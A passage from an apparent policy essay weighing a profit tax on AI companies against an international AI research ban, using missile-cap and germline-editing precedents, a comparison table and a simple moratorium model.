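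Amodei's comparison with missile caps is closer, because those agreements bound the two strongest rivals. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads rose steeply despite the freeze on launchers. A limit on FLOP would similarly encourage developers to get more from the permitted computation by improving their algorithms.

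Limits on editing the human germline, the genes that people pass to their children, have held for a different reason. In a 2020 survey of national policies, 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

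No treaty was needed to restrain germline editing, but there was little rivalry to overcome. No army expected edited babies to give it an advantage soon enough to be useful, and parents can already avoid most inherited diseases by screening embryos. Investors are now testing that restraint. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. If investor interest puts a ban on germline editing under pressure, a ban on AI would face far more, because investors have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

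### Removing profits and banning research compared

| | Removing profits | Banning research |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies and investors in the countries that pass the law | Everyone in the countries that join, including armed forces unless exempt |
| Ease of enactment | One legislature can act alone | The United States and China both need to agree for it to work well |
| Ease of evasion | Move abroad, relabel income or sell to the military | Hide chips, exceed limits inside permitted data centres or find better algorithms |
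| Effect on military AI | Fewer new products to buy, but no limit on a state's own projects | A limit on new frontier models, but little effect on existing ones |

The main difference between the two policies is that a research ban would also bind defence ministries. A ministry could continue its AI research under a profit tax as long as it had money and staff. Under a ban, it would also have to hide the work from inspectors and persuade its government to put the treaty at risk. Neither policy would do much to slow armed forces' use of models they already have. An army could spend years building current AI into its targeting and planning systems without breaking even MIRI's limit on training.

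It isn't clear that a ban would be easier to enact than a profit tax. Polls favour a ban, and legislators can explain it in a sentence. But a few phone calls from investors and executives stopped Trump from signing even a voluntary testing order in May 2026, and a ban threatens the same people's plans more directly than a tax, since even an 80% tax would leave them a fifth of the profit from the next model. A useful ban would also need Beijing's agreement as well as the majority in Congress that a tax requires. Without that agreement, it would be a unilateral halt, which even many supporters of a ban reject. Fudan University notes that Anthropic's own proposal for a pause depends on verified participation by frontier laboratories in several countries, which in practice means the United States and China.

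Removing profits first could make a ban easier to pass, because a smaller industry would have less money for lobbying and fewer employees and shareholders to defend it. In the moratorium model, the winner's advantage, W, may include commercial gains as well as military ones. If removing profit cut W from 1 to 0.7, the harm from losing control would need to be only half as large as before for two equal rivals to sustain a pause. If officials care only about military advantage, removing profit would not change W or their willingness to sign.

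The method of removing commercial incentives also matters. A government that nationalised the laboratories would own the projects that a ban would close, and its security agencies would probably defend them harder than any shareholder. A tax would avoid that problem, but if it bankrupted AI companies, their creditors would sell millions of chips cheaply to whoever wanted them, including foreign governments and buyers who would never appear on a register. Many of the employees who now support pacing from inside the companies would also lose their influence.

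The safest order would be to register the chips while five large companies still own most of them, and to remove the profits afterwards.
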